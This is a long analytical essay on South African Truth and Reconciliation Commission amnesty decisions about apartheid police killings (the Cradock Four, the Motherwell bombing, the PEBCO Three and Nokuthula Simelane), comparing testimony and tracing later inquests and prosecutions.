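The panel could not see why all four men had to be killed. The 1984 plan had been to kill only Goniwe. The applicants offered no evidence that Calata, Mkhonto or Mhlauli had done anything specific to cause the unrest, yet everyone who testified said all four had been primarily responsible for it. The panel called the claim that Mhlauli was a political leader "mendacious, convenient and opportunistic".

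A simpler explanation is that Goniwe's three passengers died because they were in his car and could have identified the killers. None of the applicants said so. Killing a witness would have been hard to present as a political act, so every applicant benefited if all four victims were seen as leaders.

The panel also doubted that anyone had given the order. The police could detain people without trial and had held most of the regional UDF executive for long periods, but they had not used these powers against any of the four. The applicants had hoped that people would blame vigilantes, which would have worsened the unrest they claimed to be stopping. Shortly before the murders, the State Security Council had decided that officials should look into giving Goniwe his teaching post back. The applicants said they had not known this but would have killed him anyway. The panel replied that if they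 would have ignored the Council's decision, they could hardly claim to have been following orders.

This argument about orders is weaker than the panel suggested. The officers' side had argued that the reinstatement might be a smokescreen, and a policeman with a secret order to kill would have had good reason to ignore it. Botha's private instruction about Khotso House also suggests that the Council's formal decisions are poor evidence of what its members wanted. The panel nevertheless concluded that "Goniwe's death was not contemplated" at that level. Even if the panel was right to disbelieve the six policemen, it may have been wrong to clear the people above them.

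The refusal did not depend on this point. The panel found the six officers forgetful on crucial matters and concluded that they had not told everything they knew. It also had reservations about their political objective. Snyman's failure to testify would ordinarily have been enough to defeat his application, but all six relied on the same version, so the panel decided their applications together. Because they shared that version, every applicant depended on Van Zyl's credibility.

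Only De Kock received amnesty, for defeating the ends of justice through his advice about the gun. He testified that Van Zyl regarded the weapon as a collector's item and wanted to keep it, which Van Zyl denied. The panel found De Kock an impressive witness. Just before the panel was due to deliver its decision, the victims' families asked it to reopen the hearing and hear more evidence. The panel refused and said it would give reasons on request if necessary.

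### Fraud, defection or blackmail

The Motherwell applicants agreed about most of what they had done. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Motherwell decision, Gideon Nieuwoudt, who commanded the Port Elizabeth branch's intelligence unit, told his commander, Gilbert, that he suspected several colleagues of a security breach. Gilbert first suggested transferring them and ordered their deaths only after Nieuwoudt raised the matter again. He then sent Nieuwoudt to Van Rensburg in Pretoria for help.

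Van Rensburg brought in De Kock. Wybrand du Toit and Jacobus Kok, of the Branch's technical division, helped make a remote-controlled bomb. De Kock sent three of his men, Marthinus Ras, Lionel Snyman and Nicolaas Vermeulen, to shoot the victims with Eastern bloc weapons if the bomb failed. The police lured Mgoduka, Faku, Sakati and Sergeant Desmond Mpipa into collecting a car from a secluded spot. Around midnight on 14 December 1989, the bomb killed all four and scattered wreckage over a radius of 200 metres.

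The applicants disagreed about the reason. In October 1997, in testimony published by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, De Kock said that he and Nieuwoudt had gone to Van Rensburg's house early one morning, where Nieuwoudt told him that two policemen and a former ANC member were causing trouble. The three men had intercepted cheques meant for trade unions and left-wing organisations and kept the money. The branch was under pressure to charge them, and they had threatened to reveal its other crimes if it did. De Kock said that nobody used the word "kill", but he understood that the men had to die.

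De Kock then had doubts about killing policemen over a fraud. He said he drove to headquarters and asked Van Rensburg again, who told him the men could expose "the Goniwe case" and many similar ones. This persuaded him. He had learned soon after the Cradock murders who some of the killers were, and he believed that exposure would destroy the Security Branch. Nofomela and Dirk Coetzee had gone public about Vlakplaas only weeks earlier.

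Nieuwoudt testified that the four men were killed only because the ANC had recruited them. He said he knew of the fraud only because Gilbert had mentioned it in passing. For the recruitment claim, he relied on an informer's hearsay and on coded letters that Mgoduka had supposedly written to known ANC addresses. The panel found the letters ridiculous as evidence, because Mgoduka knew that the police intercepted mail to those addresses. Nieuwoudt also described a recording of the men talking. The panel thought it showed, at most, that they were considering an approach to the ANC.

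Van Rensburg broadly supported Nieuwoudt. He said Gilbert had told him someone had authorised the operation. He also said he had been in a hurry that morning and had gone straight from home to another appointment. If so, De Kock could not have found him at his office. But Ras said he had gone with De Kock to the office that day and had heard the Port Elizabeth operation mentioned. Ras's account confirmed the visit, but not what Van Rensburg had said about Goniwe.

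The panel accepted De Kock's version without hesitation. De Kock did not know the victims, so he could only have learned the details of the fraud from Nieuwoudt, who claimed to know almost nothing about it. Nieuwoudt also conceded that someone had mentioned the Goniwe killing and that three of the dead men had taken part in it. Van Rensburg's evidence about the fraud contradicted his own written application. He was also a doubtful witness because he had passed on the instructions that the Cradock killers acted on. If De Kock was right, Van Rensburg had helped to kill three people who could have incriminated him.

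The panel went too far in saying that De Kock had no reason to implicate anyone falsely. De Kock had testified that he offered evidence to prosecutors after Van Rensburg asked a court to keep his name out of public reports. He said that the generals were once again "running away from the truth" and that he wanted them to answer for what they had done. But his version hurt his amnesty application by making the killings harder to present as political, though he needed amnesty less because he already had indemnity from prosecution for Motherwell and the civil claims had been settled. Ras, who had been convicted of the murders, had no such protection and would have gained more by supporting Nieuwoudt's story about the ANC.

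Even if De Kock reported the conversation correctly, Van Rensburg may have exaggerated the link with Cradock. De Kock was reluctant to kill colleagues over stolen cheques, and citing the Goniwe murder was an obvious way to persuade him. The motives could also all be true. Policemen facing a fraud charge might have threatened to expose old murders and considered taking their information to the ANC. In that case Nieuwoudt would have told the Committee only the part that sounded political.

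### The refusal of December 1999

On 10 December 1999 the panel refused amnesty to all nine applicants. It found that the police had killed the men to stop their threats and hide the Branch's illegal activities, which was not a political objective under the Act. Nieuwoudt had no reasonable basis for thinking that the men belonged to the ANC, and he admitted that he considered killing them unnecessary. Van Rensburg, who knew most of them, had no reason to doubt their loyalty. Only De Kock had made full disclosure, but amnesty also required a political objective.

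The applicants also disagreed about how many people they had meant to kill. Nieuwoudt said four, and De Kock said that Nieuwoudt had spoken of only three. The panel believed De Kock, because the branch had not planned to charge all four men with fraud and only those facing charges had a reason to make threats. It concluded that the fourth victim died only because he was with the others.

The Cradock case gives another reason to believe De Kock. He said that the targets were two policemen and a former ANC member, which correctly describes Faku, Mgoduka and Sakati, the three men who had helped to kill Goniwe. Mpipa would then be the fourth victim, who died by chance. The match could be a coincidence, since the Motherwell decision does not name the man who died by chance, and the fraud suspects may have been a different three. But De Kock did not know the men, so he is unlikely to have chosen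 a description that fitted them.

### The court review and the rehearing

Nieuwoudt, Van Rensburg, Du Toit and Ras asked the High Court to review the refusal. The court set it aside in 2001 and ordered the Minister of Justice to appoint a new panel. A Truth and Reconciliation Commission account records this outcome but not the court's reasons. In a later case, the Western Cape High Court took the test for such reviews from the Nieuwoudt judgment. Under that test, a court decides whether the Committee's decision was rationally connected to the facts and reasoning behind it. A court can therefore set aside a refusal without finding that the applicants told the truth.

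Judges Ronnie Pillay and John Motata and the advocate Francis Bosman heard the case as the new panel in 2004. Pillay and Bosman had signed the Cradock decision, so they knew the earlier case well. They had also found Van Rensburg untruthful about it, which he could reasonably have seen as a disadvantage.

De Kock testified again in July 2004 and accused Van der Merwe of protecting the generals. In a statement that Nieuwoudt's lawyer gave to the press, Van der Merwe denied this but said that De Kock should receive a pardon, as Mail & Guardian's *Former police boss rejects protection claims* (2004) reported.

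The panel granted amnesty to Du Toit and Ras on 29 August 2005. Mabandla (2007) confirmed the date when, as Minister of Justice, she published the grants in *Notice under Section 47A of the Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation*. Nieuwoudt had died of lung cancer eleven days before the decision. In December 2005, the Mail & Guardian's *Committee refuses amnesty for Nieuwoudt* (2005) reported that his application had failed, as had that of Van Rensburg, who had also died.

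Wagener, the generals' lawyer, also represented Nieuwoudt and Du Toit. He said in the Mail & Guardian's *Govt concedes Nieuwoudt amnesty refusal* (2005) that two of the three panel members had refused Nieuwoudt amnesty, apparently because he had not made full disclosure, while the third would have granted it to all three men. Wagener complained that nobody had ever said which facts Nieuwoudt was hiding. He said his client had given "a consistent version through all the hearings over 10 years".

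The request for specifics was reasonable, since an applicant cannot answer a charge of incomplete disclosure without knowing what is missing. But the 1999 decision had already specified two omissions, the reason for the killings and the number of people the police had meant to kill. The claim of consistency is also doubtful. According to De Kock, the accused at the Motherwell trial had denied any involvement, and the applicants later sought amnesty for perjury as well as murder. Even if their accounts had been consistent, they could have omitted the same fact each time.

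Amnesty required a political objective, so the new panel must have accepted that Du Toit and Ras had one for their part in the bombing, although the 1999 panel had found that the killings had none. The new panel probably distinguished between men who carried out an order and men who knew the reason for it. Du Toit supplied a bomb and Ras was there to shoot if it failed, and either could have done his job without knowing much about the victims. Nieuwoudt had proposed the killings and Van Rensburg had recruited De Kock, so they had far more to disclose.

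### How separate hearings helped to hide the link

The two 1999 panels shared a member, Denzil Potgieter, but neither decision combines the evidence from both cases. The Cradock decision mentions in brackets that Faku, Mgoduka and Sakati "were subsequently murdered in another incident". It does not say who killed them or why, although Van Rensburg and Lotz were also applying for amnesty for those murders.

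The Committee judged disclosure incident by incident, so neither panel had to go further. The Cradock panel could refuse amnesty because the applicants had concealed how the plan began, and the Motherwell panel could do so once it knew that the motive was to protect the Branch's secrets, whatever they were. De Kock had said that Van Rensburg mentioned many cases besides Goniwe's, but the decision refers only to "other sensitive matters". These matters may have included the deaths of the PEBCO Three, for which the Committee also refused Nieuwoudt amnesty.

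The law allowed a wider inquiry than this. The Committee expected an applicant to disclose any later concealment of his crime. If Van Rensburg helped to kill the Motherwell victims because of what they knew about the Cradock murders, the killings were part of that concealment, and he should have told the Cradock panel about them. The decision does not address whether he had this duty.

Each of Van Rensburg's accounts described a fairly minor role. He said he passed on Snyman's order in the Cradock case and found someone to help with Gilbert's in the Motherwell case. Read together, the accounts show that he helped to arrange the deaths of three men who could have testified about the Cradock murders, in which he was himself involved. He therefore had his own motive for the bombing, which neither account disclosed.

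In each case, the officers also insisted that they had chosen all four victims. But the Cradock panel thought that the original plan was to kill one man, and the Motherwell panel found that the police had meant to kill three. The officers needed to claim that every death was planned because they could not easily present an unplanned death as a political act. A panel that saw this claim in one case might have put it down to a confused memory or an unusual operation, but its appearance in two cases from the same branch suggests that the officers had a standard way of explaining away the deaths of bystanders.

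The bombing also made the Cradock story easier to maintain. The Cradock decision places six men in the operation that night, and the bombing killed three of them, Faku, Mgoduka and Sakati. The survivors, Van Zyl, Taylor and Lotz, were co-applicants who gave the same account. The dead men would have had much less reason to support it, since their superiors had been about to let them face prosecution. Without their testimony, the panel had to rely on Van Jaarsveld, who knew about the 1984 plan but not the murders, and De Kock, who had heard about the murders afterwards.

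There was good reason to keep the cases apart, since a man should not lose amnesty for one killing because of disputed evidence about another that he has had no chance to answer. The Committee refused Van Rensburg and Lotz amnesty in both cases, so separate hearings did not help the main officers obtain it. But the same panel could fairly have heard the cases one after the other and let every party question the witnesses in both. It could then have asked Van Rensburg in public whether he had helped to kill the men who knew what he had done in 1985.

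### The inquest reopened in 2025

Nobody ever prosecuted the six officers for the Cradock murders, and all of them had died by the time a new inquest began in 2025. In March 2026, De Kock testified before Judge Nomathamsanqa Beshe in Gqeberha (formerly Port Elizabeth) and again denied taking part in the killings. According to AP (2026), he said one of the policemen had asked him for another firearm and had asked whether they could "interfere with the ballistics".

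Accounts differ about what he did in response. Sowetan's *Emotions run high as ‘Prime Evil’ faces scrutiny in court* (2026) reported that he admitted changing the barrel of a firearm, but in 1999 the Committee gave him amnesty for advising Van Zyl to throw the gun into the sea. Neither the decision's summary of his evidence nor its grant of amnesty mentions changing a barrel. The newspaper may have compressed his evidence, but if he did change a barrel, the witness the Committee favoured may also have left something out.

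De Kock told the inquest that the policemen in the Motherwell bombing died because they might have exposed the people behind the Cradock murders. He had said much the same in 1997. His knowledge of the motive still came from Nieuwoudt and Van Rensburg, so repeating the claim did not make it stronger evidence. Only Van Rensburg had told him about the link with Goniwe.

De Kock's evidence about who ordered the Cradock murders was less clear. Daily Maverick reported that he thought the Port Elizabeth branch had planned them independently. But Sowetan reported that he told the former ministers' lawyers they were mistaken if they thought Botha and the ministers had not known. Both statements could be true if the ministers learned of the murders later or approved a plan that came from Port Elizabeth. De Kock denied any part in the planning, so he could only infer who was responsible.

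In Daily Maverick's *'Ramaphosa on hit list'* (2026), he said that "permanently remove from society" was "icing sugar" that hid an intention to kill. He said he had received names of people to be "removed from society" and had refused to kill them because they were activists, not terrorists. He claimed that one list of 33 names included Cyril Ramaphosa, now South Africa's president. If this is true, the phrase already had a settled meaning in the police, and an officer could refuse such an order.

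De Kock also described General Engelbrecht's visit to Port Elizabeth. He said the city did not need Engelbrecht's help because it had one of the country's best murder and robbery units. He concluded that someone higher up had sent Engelbrecht to remove evidence against the Security Branch. The visit was suspicious, but De Kock was again inferring its purpose.

Barend du Plessis, a minister in the 1980s (not the police applicant of the same surname), also gave evidence that month. He agreed that "permanent removal from society" implied murder, but claimed that others had misunderstood the order and gone beyond what he had authorised. Vlok and the generals had used much the same defence in the 1990s. Du Plessis's concession makes the defence harder to accept from him, and it also weakens the 1999 panel's conclusion that nobody at the level of the State Security Council had contemplated Goniwe's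 death.

The inquest began its fourth sitting on 30 November 2026. eNCA's *Cradock Four inquest resumes, key apartheid figures to face testimony* (2026) reported that lawyers would cross-examine De Kock and a former minister, Samuel de Beer, and question Bantu Holomisa, the deputy defence minister. The next day, Fengu's *Coded language, verbal instructions used to order apartheid hits* (2026) reported that De Kock had cast doubt on the integrity of the state's records from the period. If he is right, the lack of a written order cannot clear the ministers, and the court would have to rely heavily on the memories of the few surviving witnesses. Beshe was still hearing evidence then and had made no finding.

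## Subordinates against commanders: the PEBCO Three and Nokuthula Simelane

The Motherwell bomb killed three black members of the Port Elizabeth branch who could have contradicted their officers about the murder of the Cradock Four. In two other cases, the black members of the team lived to testify, and they described much worse treatment of the victims than their white commanders admitted. These cases were the murder of three activists, the PEBCO Three, in May 1985 and the disappearance of Nokuthula Simelane, an ANC courier, in 1983.

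### The abduction of the PEBCO Three

Sipho Hashe, Qaqawuli Godolozi and Champion Galela led the Port Elizabeth Black Civic Organisation (PEBCO), a UDF affiliate. Hashe telephoned Tozamile Botha, a PEBCO founder exiled in Lusaka, to ask for help raising money, and Botha thought that some might come from or through the British Embassy. Gideon Nieuwoudt intercepted the call. According to the National Prosecuting Authority's *NPA to open inquest into the deaths of the PEBCO Three* (2025), he paid an informer to pose as an embassy official with a donation to discuss. On 8 May 1985 the three men went to Port Elizabeth airport to meet the informer, and policemen abducted them.

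The police took the PEBCO Three to Post Chalmers, a disused police station near Cradock, and killed them there a day or two later. In decision AC/99/0223, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission traced the plan to Hermanus du Plessis, who suggested the killings to Harold Snyman. Snyman agreed, and Du Plessis told Johannes van Zyl to put a team together. Van Zyl chose Nieuwoudt and Gerhardus Lotz. All these men except Nieuwoudt also applied for amnesty for the Cradock murders, which took place seven weeks later.

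A team from Vlakplaas under Captain Roelf Venter helped with the abduction. It was in the Eastern Cape at the time, tracing guerrillas and assisting in putting down unrest. The team included a white warrant officer, Gerhardus Beeslaar, and three black men, Joe Mamasela, Kimani Mogoai and Johannes Koole. People at the hearing called all three "the askaris", although Koole was an ordinary policeman who had never belonged to a liberation movement.

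The Port Elizabeth officers denied any knowledge of the disappearance until they applied for amnesty. The National Prosecuting Authority dates the first disclosure to Nieuwoudt's testimony in November 1997, but the Committee recorded that Mamasela had revealed his own involvement in 1994, before Parliament passed the amnesty law.

Mamasela testified about the murders but never applied for amnesty, so he had none to lose if the Committee disbelieved him. The Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished Business* describes him as a notorious killer who murdered at least forty activists. It gives two accounts of his recruitment, one that he was a common thief awaiting trial and the other that he belonged to a liberation movement. The Committee treated him as a former MK guerrilla. Its decision does not explain what protected him from prosecution. Prosecutors could offer indemnity to a witness who told the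 truth, and they may have considered Mamasela such a witness, since they later charged Koole but not him.

### Conflicting accounts of Post Chalmers

The witnesses agreed that they had abducted the three men and taken them to Post Chalmers, but they disagreed about who had seized the men at the airport and how. They also disagreed about most of what happened after the men reached Post Chalmers.

| Question | Van Zyl, Nieuwoudt and Lotz | Mogoai and Koole | Mamasela |
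|---|---|---|---|
| Who questioned the captives? | Only the Port Elizabeth officers, and superficially | The officers led, and all the Vlakplaas men took part | The Vlakplaas men took part |
| Did anyone assault them? | No | Yes; both admitted assaulting Hashe and Godolozi | Yes; the whole Vlakplaas team and senior officers from different parts of the country tortured them |
| Did the policemen drink? | No | Yes | Yes |
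| How did the captives die? | Each officer shot one of them after the Vlakplaas men had left | They denied torturing anyone to death | The torturers murdered them |

The officers said they had wanted the Vlakplaas men only for the abduction and had not told them that the captives would die, so they had asked a few superficial questions to make the operation look like an ordinary interrogation. Around noon the next day, Du Plessis came to tell them that nobody had seen the abduction. After he left, the officers shot the three men and burned the bodies on a pile of diesel-soaked wood. Nieuwoudt said he threw the remains into the Fish River on the way home.

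Mogoai and Koole said they had beaten Hashe and Godolozi during the questioning while Galela screamed in a cell. The Committee accepted this, partly because the two men were incriminating themselves, but the white applicants had also made several damaging admissions.

Beeslaar admitted he had kicked Hashe, whose head was covered with a cloth, because he wanted to speak to him, but he could not remember what about. Nobody reprimanded him, which the Committee took as a sign that assaults were normal there. Nieuwoudt said Hashe and Godolozi had offered to become informers, which is hard to explain if he had asked them only a few harmless questions. Venter and Beeslaar also confirmed that the men had been drinking.

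Venter said the captives had shown no signs of assault when he arrived the next day, but he also said that cloths covered their faces. Du Plessis described them as relaxed and was sure they would have complained to him if anyone had hurt them. The Committee found it unlikely that men whom the police had lured into a trap and taken to a deserted building would have complained to another policeman. Du Plessis also claimed that nobody had planned to interrogate them, but Nieuwoudt remembered him asking whether they had revealed anything new. The Committee concluded that Du Plessis had chosen "to collude with the PE Group", although it did not suggest that he had witnessed the torture.

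Some applicants argued that they had to disclose only the offences for which they wanted amnesty, and nobody from Port Elizabeth had asked for amnesty for assault. The Committee rejected this argument because the assaults were part of the same incident. It refused amnesty to Van Zyl, Nieuwoudt and Lotz for the abduction and murders, and to Beeslaar for the abduction and assault. It also refused Du Plessis amnesty.

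Snyman, however, received amnesty for ordering the abduction and murders. The decision gives no separate reason for this, but he had followed the "need to know" rule and asked for no details of the killings, so he may have had nothing to conceal about the assaults. Du Plessis, by contrast, went to Post Chalmers and had to say what he saw there. On these facts, a commander whom the rule had kept ignorant in 1985 could more easily satisfy the Committee fourteen years later.

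Mogoai was the only other successful applicant. The Committee found him an impressive witness, although he could not identify any of the officers who took part in the assaults. This made little difference because the officers admitted they were there.

Koole had given prosecutors a statement that repeatedly implicated Nieuwoudt, a white officer, but at the hearing he denied making those allegations. He had signed the statement and initialled a handwritten correction. The Committee heard from Captain De Lange, who had taken the statement, and believed him. It refused Koole amnesty for being untruthful, so his attempt to retract the allegations hurt his application.

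The Committee did not decide exactly how the three men died. It said it got "little assistance" from Mamasela, whose evidence supported the other two on the assaults but was contradictory and sometimes improbable. Nobody else confirmed his claim that the whole team took part in the murders.

### What investigators found at Post Chalmers

In 2007 the National Prosecuting Authority's missing persons team excavated the site of the fire and drained a nearby septic tank. Its leader, Madeleine Fullard, told the Mail & Guardian that the team had removed about 260 kilograms of material and found just over 12 kilograms of burnt bone in it. Rousseau (2016), in *Eastern Cape Bloodlines I*, writes that the remains belonged to the PEBCO Three and two other activists, Siphiwo Mthimkulu and Topsy Madaka, who had died in a separate incident.

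The excavation disproved much of the officers' account of how they disposed of the bodies. They said they had collected the ashes in black plastic bags for Nieuwoudt to throw into the river. The National Prosecuting Authority's *Prosecuting Authority on Pebco three final investigation report* points out that nobody could have put the hot contents of the fire into plastic bags, and that the bodies had not burned to ash but had left significant fragments of bone. Very little, if anything, had left the site, and in the PEBCO case the killers had covered nearly everything with sand in the fire pit. The applicants had also denied burning tyres, but the investigators found burnt tyres at both fire sites and in both compartments of the septic tank.

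According to the National Prosecuting Authority, the applicants in the Mthimkulu and Madaka case had told the same story about plastic bags and the river. The same false detail in accounts of two separate killings is more likely to have come from a shared story than from honest mistakes. Mistakes are still possible, since an officer who saw a colleague take away one bag might have believed that it held all the remains, and Nieuwoudt's colleagues may have trusted what he told them. It is less clear what the men gained from the false detail, since they had already confessed to murder and named the place. The families lost by it, because they had no reason to think there was anything left to bury.

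The finds do not settle the argument between the officers and the askaris. Mogoai and Koole did not claim to have seen the burning, so they could not have corrected the story about the river. The investigators found bullets, and the Mail & Guardian's *Pebco Three probe uncovers more remains* (2007) also mentions spent cartridges. These fit the officers' claim that they shot their captives, but applicants had said the same about Mthimkulu and Madaka, and the police could have tortured a man before shooting him.

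### From the indictment to an inquest

In 2004 prosecutors indicted Nieuwoudt, Van Zyl and Koole. The case never reached trial because of preliminary court applications and the deaths of the accused. After Nieuwoudt had died, and while Van Zyl was seriously ill, the Justice Department recommended provisionally withdrawing the charges. The Mail & Guardian reported that the department made clear this was not an acquittal.

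The justice minister approved an inquest in 2025. In its announcement, the National Prosecuting Authority mentioned Nieuwoudt's confession and then described policemen beating, suffocating and strangling the three men while their killers barbecued meat. Nieuwoudt and his colleagues had denied the assaults and said they used guns, but a reader of the announcement could easily think he had confessed to everything it described.

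The Herald's *Pebco Three inquest enrolment postponed* (2026) named Mamasela and Beeslaar that January as the two "persons of interest". According to the Mail & Guardian's *Pebco Three inquest reopens search for justice 41 years after activists’ killings* (2026), the first sitting was due to start on 12 October 2026, with family witnesses, the investigating officer and visits to the airport and Post Chalmers. Mamasela was due to testify in 2027 if doctors found him fit. But The Herald's *Pebco Three Inquest Begins as Court Considers Suspect's Fitness to Testify* (2026) reported that the court heard his cognitive functioning was far more impaired than first thought. If he cannot testify, nobody will be able to question him again about the claims the Committee found improbable.

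### Nokuthula Simelane's detention

Nokuthula Simelane was 23 and had just completed a degree at the University of Swaziland when MK sent her to a meeting at the Carlton Centre in Johannesburg in September 1983. Norman Mkhonza, who had infiltrated the ANC for the police, met her there and lured her to the basement, where members of the Security Branch's Soweto intelligence unit forced her into the boot of a car.

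Warrant Officer Willem Coetzee (not the Dirk Coetzee of Vlakplaas) led the unit. Brigadier Muller, the head of the Soweto branch, had ordered him and his men to abduct the courier and turn her into an agent. Muller died before the Committee decided the case. The unit first held Simelane in the cleaners' quarters on the roof of a block of flats, where a group of policemen repeatedly assaulted her. All the applicants who took part accepted that this was torture. The unit then held her for four or five weeks on a farm near Northam, in the north-west of the country.

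The men who had been on the farm gave two incompatible accounts of that time, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission set out both in decision AC/2001/185. Visser, who also represented Vlok and the generals, was counsel for Coetzee and two sergeants, Anton Pretorius and Frederick Mong. Lamey represented two black constables, Veyi and Selamolela.

Coetzee, Pretorius and Mong said the serious assaults ended after the first week because Simelane had agreed to work for them, and that after that she got only an occasional slap or punch to keep her cooperative. They said she gave them information about MK in Swaziland and became a registered source. The police attacked targets themselves so that MK would believe she had passed on its orders. By their account, she had asked Coetzee not to tell the black policemen about her recruitment, for her safety. Sergeant Mothiba and another police source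 eventually drove her back to Swaziland, but she never came to the meetings her handlers had arranged, and they heard nothing more of her.

Veyi and Selamolela said Simelane never cooperated and that the assaults, led by Coetzee and the other white men, continued throughout her detention. By the end she could hardly walk and her face was barely recognisable. Both said the police had thrown her into a dam on the farm, and Selamolela said they had also given her electric shocks. Veyi last saw her lying in the boot of Coetzee's car with her hands and feet cuffed. He thought Selamolela had been with him, but Selamolela did not remember it. Veyi also said Mothiba had told him that Coetzee and Pretorius later killed her and disposed of her body.

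### Why the Committee believed the constables

The Committee found that Coetzee, Pretorius and Mong had "orchestrated their testimony" to play down their part in torturing Simelane. It could not understand why policemen would keep a willing informer on a remote farm and chain her feet. Their answer, that she might have run away, contradicted their claim that they had won her over. The Committee also did not believe the three men could have hidden her recruitment from the black policemen for about a month while involving Mothiba in it.

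The constables' earlier statements were better evidence for their version. After an article in the *Sowetan* drew attention to Simelane's disappearance, Veyi and Selamolela publicly described what had happened to her. They then gave statements to the Attorney-General, before anyone had applied for amnesty for the incident. They did not know whether their superiors would apply or what their superiors would say, so they could not have written their accounts to answer Coetzee's.

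The Committee also heard Gilbert Thwala, whom neither group of policemen could have influenced. He had been chief of staff of the MK structure that sent Simelane to Johannesburg. He said he had given her only the information she needed for her mission, which was to collect written arrangements for communicating with another unit. The white applicants claimed that her information had helped them arrest about eighteen MK members in 1984, but Thwala said she had met only one of them. The police had also taken no action against the units and houses in Swaziland that she did know about.

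The police might have had a reason to leave those houses alone, since raiding them would have exposed a new agent. Thwala also had an interest in the outcome, because Coetzee's side had suggested that MK killed Simelane after she returned. But it is hard to see how Simelane could have been useful as an agent. When she failed to contact him, Thwala told her unit to stop its operations, secured the houses she knew and warned her family that she had disappeared. After that, anyone returning from several weeks' absence would have faced many questions.

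The Committee found Thwala honest, but not every detail in his evidence was correct. It adopted the date he gave for the meeting, Saturday 11 September 1983, although 11 September was a Sunday that year.

De Jager, one of the three panel members, agreed with the result but noted, without giving specifics, that he did not accept some aspects of the panel's assessment of the witnesses. He stated only that the three white men had failed to convince him that they had disclosed everything, which is narrower than finding that they had orchestrated their evidence.

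### The decision about Simelane's fate

The Committee granted amnesty for the abduction to everyone who had taken part in it, including Coetzee, Pretorius and Mong. It refused those three amnesty for the torture but granted it to both constables.

This differs from the PEBCO decision, in which the panel refused to separate offences committed in one "continuous train of events". That panel denied Beeslaar amnesty for an abduction he had described without serious challenge, because he hid what he knew about the assaults. Coetzee hid the extent of Simelane's torture and still received amnesty for abducting her. De Jager sat on both panels. The offences in Simelane's case took place over more than a month, which gave some reason to treat them separately, but the decision does not discuss the difference.

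The Committee then said it was "not necessary" to decide what had finally happened to Simelane. It had already rejected the only account in which she left police custody alive, and had found that she never returned to Swaziland. The obvious inference is that the police killed her or that she died of her injuries. But nobody had applied for amnesty for her death, and a finding that named her killers would have amounted to convicting them without a trial.

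Mothiba, the most important missing witness, had died, so neither side's lawyers could question him. Coetzee said Mothiba drove Simelane to Swaziland, but Veyi said Mothiba told him that Coetzee and Pretorius had killed her. The decision does not name the other man who supposedly escorted her and records no evidence from him, so Coetzee had no available witness to the journey on which his account depended.

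### The prosecution

Andrew Leask, the lead investigator, told the Khampepe Commission, an inquiry into delays in these prosecutions, that the case had been ready for trial. He said the justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, had halted it by ordering prosecutors to freeze all cases arising from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, according to allAfrica's *The Chilling Case of Nokuthula Simelane* (2026). Daily Maverick's *SAPS refusal to pay legal costs stalled post-TRC Simelane prosecution* (2026) dates the order to 2004.

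Prosecutors finally charged Coetzee, Pretorius, Mong and Msebenzi Timothy Radebe in 2016. Radebe had not applied for amnesty in the case. The police service then refused to pay for the men's defence. They went to court and won, because the judge held that the service had inherited the old police force's obligations. In September 2026 Nathi Nhleko, a former police minister, told the Khampepe Commission that the refusal had effectively stopped the prosecution, but said police officials had made the decision without him.

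By then only Coetzee and Pretorius were still alive. Coetzee had claimed that he was no longer mentally competent, but in 2024 he was declared fit to stand trial, based on the findings of doctors who had observed him at a psychiatric hospital. Daily Maverick gave no trial date. Simelane's family still does not know where her remains are.

### Why the subordinates broke away

Separate lawyers helped the Committee hear both versions of each case. Lamey could challenge Coetzee on Veyi's behalf, which Visser could not have done while representing Coetzee. In the Simelane case, the constables had made their statements before they had separate representation, so it did not cause the disagreement. The disagreement is probably one reason they needed another lawyer.

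Their low rank mattered more. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that 86 per cent of the security force applicants were white, and that all the black applicants had been of extremely low rank, often after many years of service, which it blamed on racism in the police. A black constable could hardly have planned or approved an operation, so he did not need to defend the decision. He could also satisfy the political part of the amnesty test by saying that a white superior had ordered him to act against a member of MK. Veyi and Selamolela did this, and the Committee accepted it. Making Coetzee look worse put their own applications at less risk.

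Race and rank are hard to separate here, but the Simelane case suggests that race had its own effect. Coetzee was a warrant officer, and Pretorius and Mong were sergeants, so none of them was far above a constable. Yet they claimed to have kept the most important fact about their prisoner from the black members of the team. The Port Elizabeth officers also said they had hidden the planned murders from the askaris. In each case, the claimed secrecy explained why the black witnesses remembered something different, so the officers did not have to prove that those witnesses were lying. Keeping such secrets would have given their black colleagues little reason to feel loyal to them. Even if the officers invented the secrecy later, they expected the Committee to find it believable that they treated black colleagues this way.

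The way the police had recruited some askaris and killed others gave them further reasons to feel little loyalty. But the killings could also have frightened them into silence. Koole's retraction shows that a subordinate might still try to protect an officer years later. He was the only ordinary policeman among the three black Vlakplaas witnesses, which may have made a difference, but the decision does not explain why he changed his evidence.

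Early statements to prosecutors made it harder for the men to bring their accounts into line with those of their superiors. Mamasela, Koole, Veyi and Selamolela had all made disclosures before the white officers applied for amnesty. Any of them who later adopted an officer's version would have had to explain the change, which Koole could not do.

### The subordinates' own motives

Visser's clients argued that Veyi and Selamolela were hostile to their white superiors and were minimising their own role. The Committee replied that the two men had no reason to exaggerate torture they had confessed to. This was a strong answer for their first statements, when they were admitting to serious crimes without amnesty. It was weaker by the time of the hearing, because they had then applied for amnesty, which would cover five weeks of torture on Coetzee's orders as easily as one week.

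They might also have had something to gain from talking to prosecutors. A man who confesses may hope to become a witness instead of a defendant, and he is a more useful witness if he can implicate someone more senior. This gives him a reason to describe his superior as the leader and himself as a follower, even when the rest of his story is true. Veyi and Selamolela both said the white men led the assaults. They were probably right, since Coetzee was in command, but their evidence does not show how much violence they used on their own initiative.

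The differences between their accounts make it less likely that they had rehearsed. They shared a lawyer but disagreed about the electric shocks and the last sighting of Simelane. Selamolela had post-traumatic stress, which doctors said had affected his memory. If the two had agreed on a story, both would surely have said they saw her in the boot of the car.

Mogoai and Koole had a similar interest in ending their story before the killings. They admitted to assault but said they had taken no part in the killings. The Port Elizabeth officers also said that the Vlakplaas men had left by then, and the Committee accepted this. Only Mamasela contradicted it. The agreement between the two groups carries less weight because it suited both. It supported the askaris' claim that they had not killed anyone, and it let the officers describe three quick shootings instead of deaths under torture.

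He may have told the truth about a murder that everyone else had a reason to deny. He did not need the Committee's approval, and he had spoken before there was an amnesty to apply for. But he also had a reason to exaggerate, because naming more participants reduced his share of the blame and made him more valuable to prosecutors. His claim that senior officers had come from other parts of the country should have been fairly easy to support with another witness or a travel record, but the decision mentions neither.

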